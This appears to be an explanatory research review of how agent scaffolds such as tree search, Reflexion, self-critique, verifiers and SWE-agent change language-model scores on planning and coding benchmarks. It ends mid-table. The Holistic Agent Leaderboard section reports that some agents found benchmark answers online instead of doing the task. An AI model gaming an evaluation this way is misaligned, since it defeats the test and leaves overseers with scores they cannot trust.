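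In the Game of 24, however, success depended more on the model proposing equations than on the model scoring them. When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for scoring only, the success rate fell from 74% to 64%. When GPT-3.5 proposed the equations and GPT-4 scored them, it fell to 31%. Judging whether two or three small numbers can make 24 is probably easier than judging a half-written database query, so a weaker scorer does less damage. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that search works best where something can check the result reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

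Search can also fail because it runs out of tokens. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on small Llama models, the kind of model that most needs help. With a limit of 3,000 tokens per problem, a form of Monte Carlo tree search with the 8-billion-parameter model gave no answer to 74% of the problems in Math500, a mathematics benchmark. With 10,000 tokens, it still left 31% unanswered. The method needs many trials before its estimates of each branch become reliable. The other method saved tokens by merging similar branches, but this discarded useful paths. It used about 2,000 tokens whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000.

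### What the gains were worth

Three of these studies tested a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without search, so one can calculate what share of the gap between the two models was closed by search. The creative writing scores come from another experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated the coherence of short passages from 1 to 10.

| Test | Weaker model | Weaker model with search | Stronger model | Stronger model with search | Share of the gap closed |
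|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | 5.16 | 6.62 | 6.93 | 7.56 | 82% |
| HumanEval (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | 46.9% | 83.8% | 80.1% | 92.7% | 111% |
| VisualWebArena (Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o) | 7.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.4% | 81% |
| WebArena (Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o) | 7.6% | 10.1% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 34% |

The HumanEval row uses step-by-step prompting as GPT-3.5's baseline. The Game of 24 is missing because the two models started at 3% and 4%, too close together for the share to be meaningful. With search they reached 19% and 74%, showing a difference that ordinary prompting had hidden.

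These shares make the scaffold look more effective than it is. In the two web tests, GPT-4o did the scoring, so the Llama agent relied partly on the stronger model's judgement. In every row, the stronger model also gained from search and stayed ahead.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed another measure of such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with a scaffold, and a model of the same family would need training computation *C*′ to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computation would have.

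They estimated that LATS improved performance on HumanEval as much as training with more than ten times the computation would. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a basic prompt, and they estimated that training GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation, so ten is a lower bound. For HotPotQA the equivalent figure was about 400 times, but they called this very uncertain because it extrapolates from only two data points. They had too little data to make an estimate for Tree of Thoughts.

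LATS saves training computation but uses more computation on every problem. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it multiplied the computation per HumanEval problem by about 80. By comparison, they found that prompting a model to reason step by step gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, with at most ten times the computation. A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured, whereas more training usually improves a model across many tasks. The HumanEval result came from testing whole programs, so a gain of 10 there doesn't measure planning ability alone.

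### Models that search in their own reasoning

None of the models in these experiments had been trained to reason at length before answering. A model with that training can do some of the searching itself. *ReJump* (2025) includes the reasoning of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, on a Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 2, 8, 10 and 10. The model multiplies 8 by 2 to get 16, adds 10 − 10, which leaves 16, then tries adding 10 + 10 and overshoots to 36. Eventually it factors 24 as 3 × 8 and makes the 3 from 2 + 10/10. It proposes steps, rejects them and backtracks within a single reply, without search software.

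The first models of this kind did so unreliably. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of these puzzles but only 27% of a harder set. It rarely made arithmetic mistakes, but it often concluded that no solution existed when there was one. Three other reasoning models did little better, and some got stuck in chains of reasoning that never ended. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

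Evidence on whether a search scaffold still helps a reasoning model is indirect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the model's reasoning can get trapped on a wrong path, and suggests majority voting or Monte Carlo tree search as a complement. Its reported gain, from 79.8% to 86.7%, comes from majority voting, which samples many complete answers and takes the most common one. Extra attempts therefore still helped this model, but voting doesn't build a tree or score steps. *TreeRL* (2025) notes that classical Monte Carlo tree search can be less effective and less efficient than sampling answers independently.

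Much of the research has moved search from the scaffold into training. Wei and colleagues describe systems that use tree search to find good solutions and then train the model on them. ASTRO, summarised in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), teaches a model to reflect and backtrack as a search algorithm does. TreeRL uses tree search during reinforcement learning and reportedly gets better results than training on independently sampled answers. Where this works, the model itself does planning that the scaffold used to do.

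Reasoning can't replace every kind of search, because a model can't know what a website will show after a click until it sees the result. External search is therefore easier to justify for actions than for thoughts. But a reasoning model in a plain ReAct loop can also click, look at the result and go back, so a search scaffold would have to add more than that, such as reliable resets or a systematic record of untried branches. WebOperator scored 54.6% with GPT-4o, which lacks reasoning training, so that result doesn't show how much a reasoning model would gain from the scaffold.

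## Reflexion, self-critique and independent checks

A search scaffold scores unfinished work and drops weak branches. A simpler scaffold lets the model finish, prompts it to criticise the result and has it try again. If models can find their own mistakes this way, extra prompts alone could repair bad plans. Two scaffolds from March 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, seemed to show that models can do this, but later experiments traced much of the gain to information from outside the model, such as test results or the correct answers.

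### Self-Refine: draft, criticism, new draft

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts. The first produces a draft. The second contains the task and the draft, and the model identifies a specific fault and suggests a concrete change. The third contains the task and all earlier drafts and feedback, and the model writes a new draft. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. The prompts include worked examples, but the model receives no outside information while the loop runs.

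In one example, the draft is a program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 would be better, and the next draft uses the formula.

With Self-Refine, GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of programs, compared with 27.3% without it, and its results on writing tasks improved by much more. On school mathematics problems, its score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gains on mathematics exceeded five percentage points.

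Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine failed to improve a program or a mathematics solution. In 94% of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place or proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the model carried out good feedback badly. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, often couldn't use feedback even when the researchers supplied it.

### Reflexion: notes from failed attempts

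*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one complete attempt to the next. An agent, such as a ReAct loop, attempts the task, and an evaluator judges the result. After a failure, a model receives the record of the attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The software then resets the environment and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping only the latest one to three notes. For programming tasks, the prompt also includes the previous program and its test results.

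In one ALFWorld household game, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it finds the mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp. It then goes to desk 2, writes that it has found a lamp there, and twice issues a command that does nothing. In its note, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp.

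Shinn and colleagues present this as a correction of inefficient planning, but the agent took the mug first both times, so the model's diagnosis made no difference. Reflexion worked mainly as a memory here, because the useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which the agent had learned from the game.

| Test | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
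| ALFWorld, 134 household games (GPT-3) | about 75% | 97% | The game signals success, and a fixed rule flags repetition or more than 30 actions |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions (GPT-4) | 39% | 51% | Comparison with the correct answer |
| HumanEval, Python problems (GPT-4) | 80.1% | 91.0% | Tests that the model wrote and the software ran |
| MBPP, Python problems (GPT-4) | 80.1% | 77.1% | Tests that the model wrote and the software ran |
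| LeetCode, 40 hard problems (GPT-4) | 7.5% | 15.0% | Tests that the model wrote and the software ran |

The ALFWorld figures count a game as solved if any attempt succeeded. The agent without notes could also retry, but it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while Reflexion kept solving additional games up to the twelfth.

On HotPotQA, Reflexion raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26% to 38%, one point below GPT-4 without Reflexion. Reflexion also raised GPT-4's accuracy by 12 points, so the gap between the two models stayed at 13 points. As with LATS, both gains relied on feedback about whether each answer was correct.

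Reflexion's programming results depended on the quality of the tests the model wrote. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, so the agent often stopped too early, and Reflexion scored lower than a single attempt. An ablation on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of the tests and the notes separately. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 52% with notes but no tests, 60% with tests but no notes, and 68% with both. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the result suggests that reflecting without test results led the model to break working programs.

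Reflexion also failed to help on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds without improvement. StarChat-beta, a small open-weight model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### Correction without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether self-correction still raised scores when the correct answers were unavailable. They first had software compare each answer with the correct one and stop the revisions once the two matched. GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 59% with the correct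 answers available, but fell to 43% after two rounds without them.

The harm here comes from false alarms, as it can when a verifier checks every step. If 95.5% of answers are right before review, a review that corrected half of the wrong ones would still lower the score if it made more than about 2.4% of the right ones wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses per question, the debate solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2%. The benefit of the debate therefore seems to have come from having several answers to choose from.

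For planning, the most direct test is *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 attempted 100 problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. It wrote a plan, a checker gave feedback, and the loop continued until the checker approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed.

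| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One plan, no checking | 40% |
| GPT-4 checks its own plans | 55% |
| A conventional program checks the plans | 88% |

Self-critique did beat a single attempt here, though the extra attempts alone could explain the improvement. GPT-4 was a lenient checker, approving 54 of the 55 valid final plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Because the loop stops at the first approval, final plans are more likely than others to have been wrongly approved. These counts also exclude roughly 250 earlier plans that GPT-4 rejected.

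*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to the Game of 24, to colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and to a disguised version of Blocksworld. In almost all of these domains, GPT-4 did worse with self-critique than with a single attempt. A major cause was that it often rejected correct solutions and replaced them.

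Stechly and colleagues then removed the criticism. The software repeatedly sent GPT-4 the original prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, until a reliable checking program accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain from the more elaborate loops. Much of the apparent self-correction therefore came from the program selecting a good answer from the model's repeated guesses.

More detailed feedback may still help. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the program reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when it also identified the first error. They considered the difference minor, but it is consistent with the Rust result, in which tests helped only when the model also wrote an explanation of the failure.

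### Criticism that adds information

These results make sense if criticism helps mainly by giving the model new information. An error message, a failed test or a reliable verdict of "wrong" adds something that was missing from the prompt. A self-critique draws on the same prompt and knowledge as the draft, so it can't supply a missing fact. It can still help when a fault is easier to see than to avoid, as with a slow loop in a program.

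Sometimes the new information is an instruction missing from the first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. In Huang and colleagues' replication, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after.

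More recent work doesn't show that stronger models have overcome this problem. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. It proposes that weaker models make more shallow mistakes, which are easy to fix, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes are deeper. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) concludes that models still can't reliably revise their own errors without an external signal. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether intrinsic self-correction helps depends on the task.

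Training may change this. *The Self-Correction Illusion* describes work by Tsui (2025) on a "blind spot" that models have for their own errors but not for errors from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" reactivated correction, and Tsui traced the gap to a shortage of corrections in the training data. That suggests the models lack the habit of correcting themselves more than the ability. Models trained to reason at length may have acquired some of this habit, which would fit their resistance to planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

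A weak model can also get the outside information from a stronger one. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that small models struggle to write useful feedback but can correct themselves more reliably with a structured description of the task from a larger model. Another option is a separate evaluator, which Anthropic used in a system for multi-hour projects.

### A prewritten plan against shuffled words

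*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured planning help and final checks separately on τ²-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. The agent talks to a customer and uses tools that change a database, and a hidden program determines whether it completed the task.

The planning experiment compared four conditions on retail tasks. The agent had no plan, a plan the model wrote itself before starting, a plan a person had written for that task, or words from the shop's policy in random order. The random words had the same word count as the human-written plan and appeared in the same place in the prompt, to control for the possibility that any extra text changes the model's behaviour.

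Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the prewritten plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over the shuffled text (90% confidence interval 1.15 to 13.36), a net gain of 19 successful runs. Runs with the shuffled text scored 1.9 points higher than runs with no plan, so there is no sign that the shuffled text harmed the agents and made the real plan look better.

| Model | No plan | Shuffled text | Prewritten plan | Model's own plan |
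|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.3% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| Doubao-Pro | 52.2% | 59.4% | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| Kimi-32k | 11.6% | 18.8% | 17.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 10.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.7% |

The average depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-Turbo. Without either one, the interval includes zero, and no single model's result is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The plan helped more on tasks that needed more actions (13.0 points) than on simpler ones (2.1 points), as expected if it replaced some of the model's planning, but Zhang and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

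A model's own plan was a poor substitute for the human one, except for Qwen-Turbo, which did at least as well with its own. Qwen-Turbo could therefore apparently plan better than it did in a plain loop. Yet even the human plan closed only about a fifth of the gap between Qwen-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Qwen-Turbo still failed four tasks in five. Most of its failures must come from something other than planning, such as carrying out the steps.

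The prewritten plans may also have given the agent information that it would normally learn only from the customer. Zhang and colleagues have no record of what information the plans' author used. In their published example, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. The plan already includes an order of preference for the lamp's power source, and it prepares the agent for a change of request. The comparison also can't separate the value of a good plan from that of any clear and relevant text about the task, because shuffled words are unreadable.

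### A verifier that can only withhold

In a second retail experiment with six models, Zhang and colleagues added a verifier after each run. The verifier was a new call to the same model as the agent. It received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. It could reject a result but not repair it.

The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). This reduced the share of all runs that ended in a wrong but accepted result from 57% to 21%, and cost less than one cent per run. The check was useful even though it added no outside information, because a false alarm could not lead the model to overwrite correct work. In a smaller airline test, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong results, but it also withheld 7 of 17 correct ones (41%).

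Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 70 right. At the retail rates, the verifier passes about 58 of the 70 correct results and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. This raises accuracy among accepted results from 70% to about 83% without making the agent any better at the task, but the verifier also rejects about 12 correct results.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *a* be the share of results that are correct before the check, *c* the share of wrong results that the verifier catches, and *f* the share of correct results that it withholds. If accepting a wrong result costs *L* and withholding a correct one costs *W*, the check pays for itself (ignoring its small running cost) when

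*L*/*W* > *af* / ((1 − *a*)*c*).

| Verifier's rates | Correct before the check | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accuracy among accepted | *L*/*W* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 40 of 100 | 33 | 23 | 59% | 0.19 |
| Retail | 70 of 100 | 58 | 12 | 83% | 0.65 |
| Retail | 95 of 100 | 79 | 2 | 98% | 5.3 |
| Airline | 70 of 100 | 41 | 12 | 78% | 1.6 |

With 70 correct results and the retail rates, the verifier is worth using if a wrong result does more than about two thirds as much harm as withholding a correct one. If a person reviews everything the verifier rejects, about 30 reviews prevent 18 errors, so the check is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than about 1.7 reviews. For an agent that is 95% accurate, the check makes sense only where errors do much more harm than delays.

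The check is also less useful when actions take effect immediately. By the time the retail verifier runs, the agent may already have issued a refund or cancelled an order, and a rejection doesn't reverse it. With a draft or a software change, the agent can hold the work until it passes the check.

The average catch rate is probably too high for a good agent. Zhang and colleagues' results for each model imply that the two DeepSeek models, which succeeded on about 62% of their runs, caught only 8 of their 34 wrong results, while GLM-4-Flash and Qwen-Turbo, which succeeded on about 10%, caught 54 of 73. If an agent with 70% accuracy had the DeepSeek models' catch rate and the same 17% false-alarm rate, accuracy among accepted results would rise only to about 72%. The counts are small, but they are consistent with the idea that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder for it to detect.

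Zhang and colleagues also compared the value of planning and checking in dollars, averaging over tasks worth $1, $5 and $20. When accepting a wrong result cost $2, the prewritten plan was worth more per run than the verifier ($1.97 against $1.53). When it cost $200, the verifier was worth more ($97 against $35). This calculation assigns no cost to withholding correct results, so it overstates the verifier's value.

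A full scaffold with a plan, repairs, memory, tool rules and a verifier prevented barely more wrong acceptances than the verifier alone. It added twelve times as much cost as the verifier did, and on tasks that changed the database, its success rate was about four percentage points lower than with no added components.

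## Coding agents on SWE-bench and CORE-Bench

Coding agents work on real software and can run their code to see what happens. In 2024, a better scaffold could nearly double a model's score on SWE-bench, a widely used test of such agents. By 2026, models scored at least as well on SWE-bench in a simple loop of about a hundred lines of code as they did in the commercial coding products tested. Yet on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, changing the scaffold still raised one model's score from 42% to 78%.

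### Fixing bugs under hidden tests

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others pass on the old code and should keep passing. The agent can't see the tests, and a problem counts as solved only if they all pass.

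In one problem, Django, a framework for building websites, queries its database during a login even when there is no username. The developers made the code return early if the username or password is missing. The fix is only a couple of lines, but the agent has to find the right place for it in a project that may have hundreds of files.

Most published comparisons use one of two subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, mostly self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

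### SWE-agent: commands designed for a model

In the first systems tested on SWE-bench, software retrieved the files that best matched the words of the issue, and the model wrote a fix in one reply without taking any actions. The best of these systems solved 3.8% of the full benchmark.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) instead ran the model in a ReAct loop with commands designed for language models. A programmer can skim a long page of search results, but a model has to process all of it, and irrelevant text can make its output worse. SWE-agent's search commands therefore return at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the model gets only a suggestion to narrow the search. When the model opens a file, it sees 100 numbered lines at a time. To edit, it gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text, and the software shows it the result. A linter checks each edit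 for syntax errors, and the software discards any edit that would introduce a serious one. The software keeps only the last five results in full and shortens each earlier one to a single line.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench, compared with 1.3% for the same model with retrieval. Yang and colleagues then varied the interface on SWE-bench Lite.

| Set-up (all with GPT-4 Turbo) | Problems solved | Part changed |
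|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no actions | 2.7% | |
| ReAct loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | |
| SWE-agent without the edit command | 10.3% | Tools |
| SWE-agent with search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | Tools |
| SWE-agent without search commands | 15.7% | Tools |
| SWE-agent without the linter | 15.0% | Error feedback |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% | Context |
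| SWE-agent showing 30 lines at a time | 14.3% | Context |
| SWE-agent with the full record of the run | 15.0% | Context |
| SWE-agent without a worked example | 16.3% | Instructions |

About half of the rise from 2.7% to 18.0% came from letting the model use an ordinary command line, and the rest came from SWE-agent's interface. Yang and colleagues put the interface's advantage at 10.7 percentage points, but they compared SWE-agent, which had a worked example, with a command-line agent that had none. The difference is seven points when both agents have an example and nine when neither does.

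The edit command made the largest difference. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use awkward search-and-replace commands, and neither showed it the result. Gaps of two or three points are fewer than ten problems, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain.

None of these parts chose the model's next step, but the limit of 50 search matches did make up for poor judgement. It forced the model to narrow its search, which a better planner would have done on its own. When results came one at a time instead, the model tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context, and it did worse than with no search tool.

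The linter mattered because GPT-4 Turbo recovered poorly from its mistakes. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the unsolved problems by cause, it attributed 52% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow and 23% to series of failed edits. Better tools could reduce the failed edits, but they would help less when the model had misunderstood the bug.

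Tool-calling errors can hide a weaker model's ability to plan and program. Dettmers (2026) describes small open-weight models that solved no problems because they got function names slightly wrong when calling tools. Matching each wrong name to the nearest real one raised the solve rate to 7%. The models also sometimes omitted the marker that closes a tool request, and adding it automatically raised the rate to 14%.

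### Agentless: a fixed order of work

SWE-agent lets the model choose every step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agentless* that the models of the time were easily confused when they directed their own work, and that one wrong step could spoil everything after it. Their software instead takes every issue through the same three stages: finding the fault, writing a fix and checking it.

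The software first gives the model the issue and a tree of file names, and the model lists the files that may contain the fault. A text-similarity search adds other candidates, and the software keeps three files. The model then gets only the outlines of those files and picks the relevant classes and functions. Finally, it gets the code for those classes and functions and lists the places to edit. The software repeats this last step to get four sets of places.

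The model writes ten possible fixes for each of the four sets, 40 in total, and 40 tests that should reproduce the bug. The software runs the tests on the old code, discards those that fail to reproduce the bug and keeps the most common one that remains. It then selects the fixes that break the fewest existing tests, prefers those that pass the new test and submits the most common one left.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53 per issue. Agentless with GPT-4o also beat SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 23.0%. Switching GPT-4o from SWE-agent to Agentless therefore added 13.7 points, almost three times the gap between the two models on SWE-agent, although that gap was only 4.7 points.

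The fixed plan explains only part of this gain, because Agentless chose among 40 fixes while SWE-agent made one attempt. Agentless edited the right files more often (69.7% of issues against 58.3%), so its orderly search probably helped, but the similarity search contributed too. The tests Agentless wrote were a weak check on its fixes. For 213 of the 300 issues, it produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of those tests accepted the developers' own fix.

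Scores also varied widely among agents that let GPT-4o choose its own steps. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, Moatless solved 24.7% of issues at only $0.14 per issue, AutoCodeRover-v2 solved 30.7%, and MentatBot, a closed commercial agent, solved 38.0%. MentatBot's result shows that an agent can leave the order of work to the model and still outscore Agentless. Agentless did establish, however, that a model can fix many bugs without planning the work.

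This was possible because most bug fixes follow the same pattern, which the designers knew in advance. *PatchPilot* (2025) calls the approach human-based planning and points out that Agentless, unlike a model in a plain loop, can't go back and reconsider where the fault lies if no fix passes the checks.

Longer jobs vary more, so a person has to write a new plan for each. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 20 long programming tasks, such as building a program from scratch or restructuring an existing one. Even the best agents of early 2026 passed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Self-correction helped slightly, and plans and guidance from people helped much more. But the human plans may also have contained information the agents lacked, as in the retail experiment by Zhang, Xu and Chen.

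### Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33%, 49% and 62%

The largest score differences on SWE-bench Verified are between a quick set-up and the best that anyone has built. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) calls these low and high elicitation, where elicitation is the effort put into getting good performance from a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

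The low setting was Pimpale and colleagues' own scaffold. It gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed one attempt of up to 50 messages and two million tokens. When the context window filled up, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions. The prompt set out five steps: find the faulty files, fix the bug, write a test, run the tests and submit. Since the low setting already included this human-written outline, adding one can't by itself explain the missing 29 points.

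The high setting used the best score on the public leaderboard from any scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Pimpale and colleagues, scaffolds at the top of such leaderboards usually offer more tools or more computation, for instance by choosing the best of several attempts. Many also build in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

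A result from Anthropic lies between the two. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% with a short prompt, a command line and an editing tool. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model could choose its own steps. In a typical run of 12 steps, it looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the code and ran the script again.

Anthropic attributes much of the reliability to careful tool design. For example, the model sometimes gave the wrong file path after moving to another folder, so Anthropic made the editing tool require full paths, which eliminated this small lapse of coherence. The model could also work until it finished or filled its 200,000-token context window. Many successful runs took hundreds of turns, which the low setting's limit of 50 messages would have cut off. If Pimpale and colleagues used the same version of the model, better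 tools and more time could account for 16 of the 29 points without any extra planning.

### mini-SWE-agent: about a hundred lines of code

The SWE-bench team later built a much simpler version of its agent, called mini-SWE-agent. It runs a plain ReAct loop and gives the model only a command line, with no special search or editing commands and no fixed order of work. In July 2025, the team reported that this agent, about 100 lines of Python, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified.

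Newer models have since solved nearly all of the benchmark's problems with the same kind of loop. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. The weakest model on the list, Command A, scored 7.8% in mini-SWE-agent, so the choice of model accounts for nearly all of the variation in scores with this loop.

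Vals AI also ran two models in commercial scaffolds, including those that their own developers sell.

| Model | Scaffold | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
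| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

Claude Code and Codex were faster and cheaper here, but less accurate. Their settings may have led to less reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. The commercial scaffolds also showed no advantage on longer problems. In all three scaffolds, GPT-5.5 solved about half of the 42 problems that take a person one to four hours. METR also found no clear gain from Claude Code in its own tests.

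These results match only part of Pimpale and colleagues' forecast. They expected the best models to score 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation by January 2026, a difference of 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, each scored 76.4% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI reports that the record at about that time was 80.9%. Simple loops had improved much faster than expected, and the difference had shrunk to about five points.

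Scaffolds still mattered for some models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI made all three changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped.

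SWE-bench Verified is also a weak test of long-horizon coherence. Of its 500 problems, 455 take a skilled person less than an hour, and only three take more than four hours.

Some of the high scores also reflect memory of the answers. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the issue never mentioned. Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 problems, so it solved at least 67 of the faulty ones, which is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI also probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recall details of some problems or their fixes. A model that remembers a fix needs little planning or help from a scaffold, so scaffolds may matter more on unfamiliar code.

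Passing the tests doesn't make a fix acceptable to a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed agents' fixes and would have rejected many that passed.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most published scores come from different scaffolds, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tried to fix this by running many models in the same scaffolds. Its team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Most runs used a scaffold specialized for the benchmark, and the team also tested a general-purpose scaffold on some benchmarks.

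The team then had language models search the records of runs on four of the benchmarks and found several ways a score can change without any change in planning. Some agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. One customer-service scaffold contained leaked data in its worked examples, so the team excluded its results. Another benchmark's prompt told agents not to guess, which lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score because it sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information.

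### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench, one of the nine benchmarks, gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench, contains prompts written specifically for such tasks.

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the benchmark's team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirmed this, reporting a score of 78%. Carlini had also found grading errors, such as answers rejected over tiny rounding differences. The team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected and removed one task that was no longer possible.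 This raised the score to 95%, with two tasks failed.

Switching the scaffold to Claude Code therefore added 36 points to the original 42%, and correcting the grading added another 17, bringing the score to 95%. Claude Code should not be credited with the whole rise, especially since some answers in the 42% run may also have deserved a better grade.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
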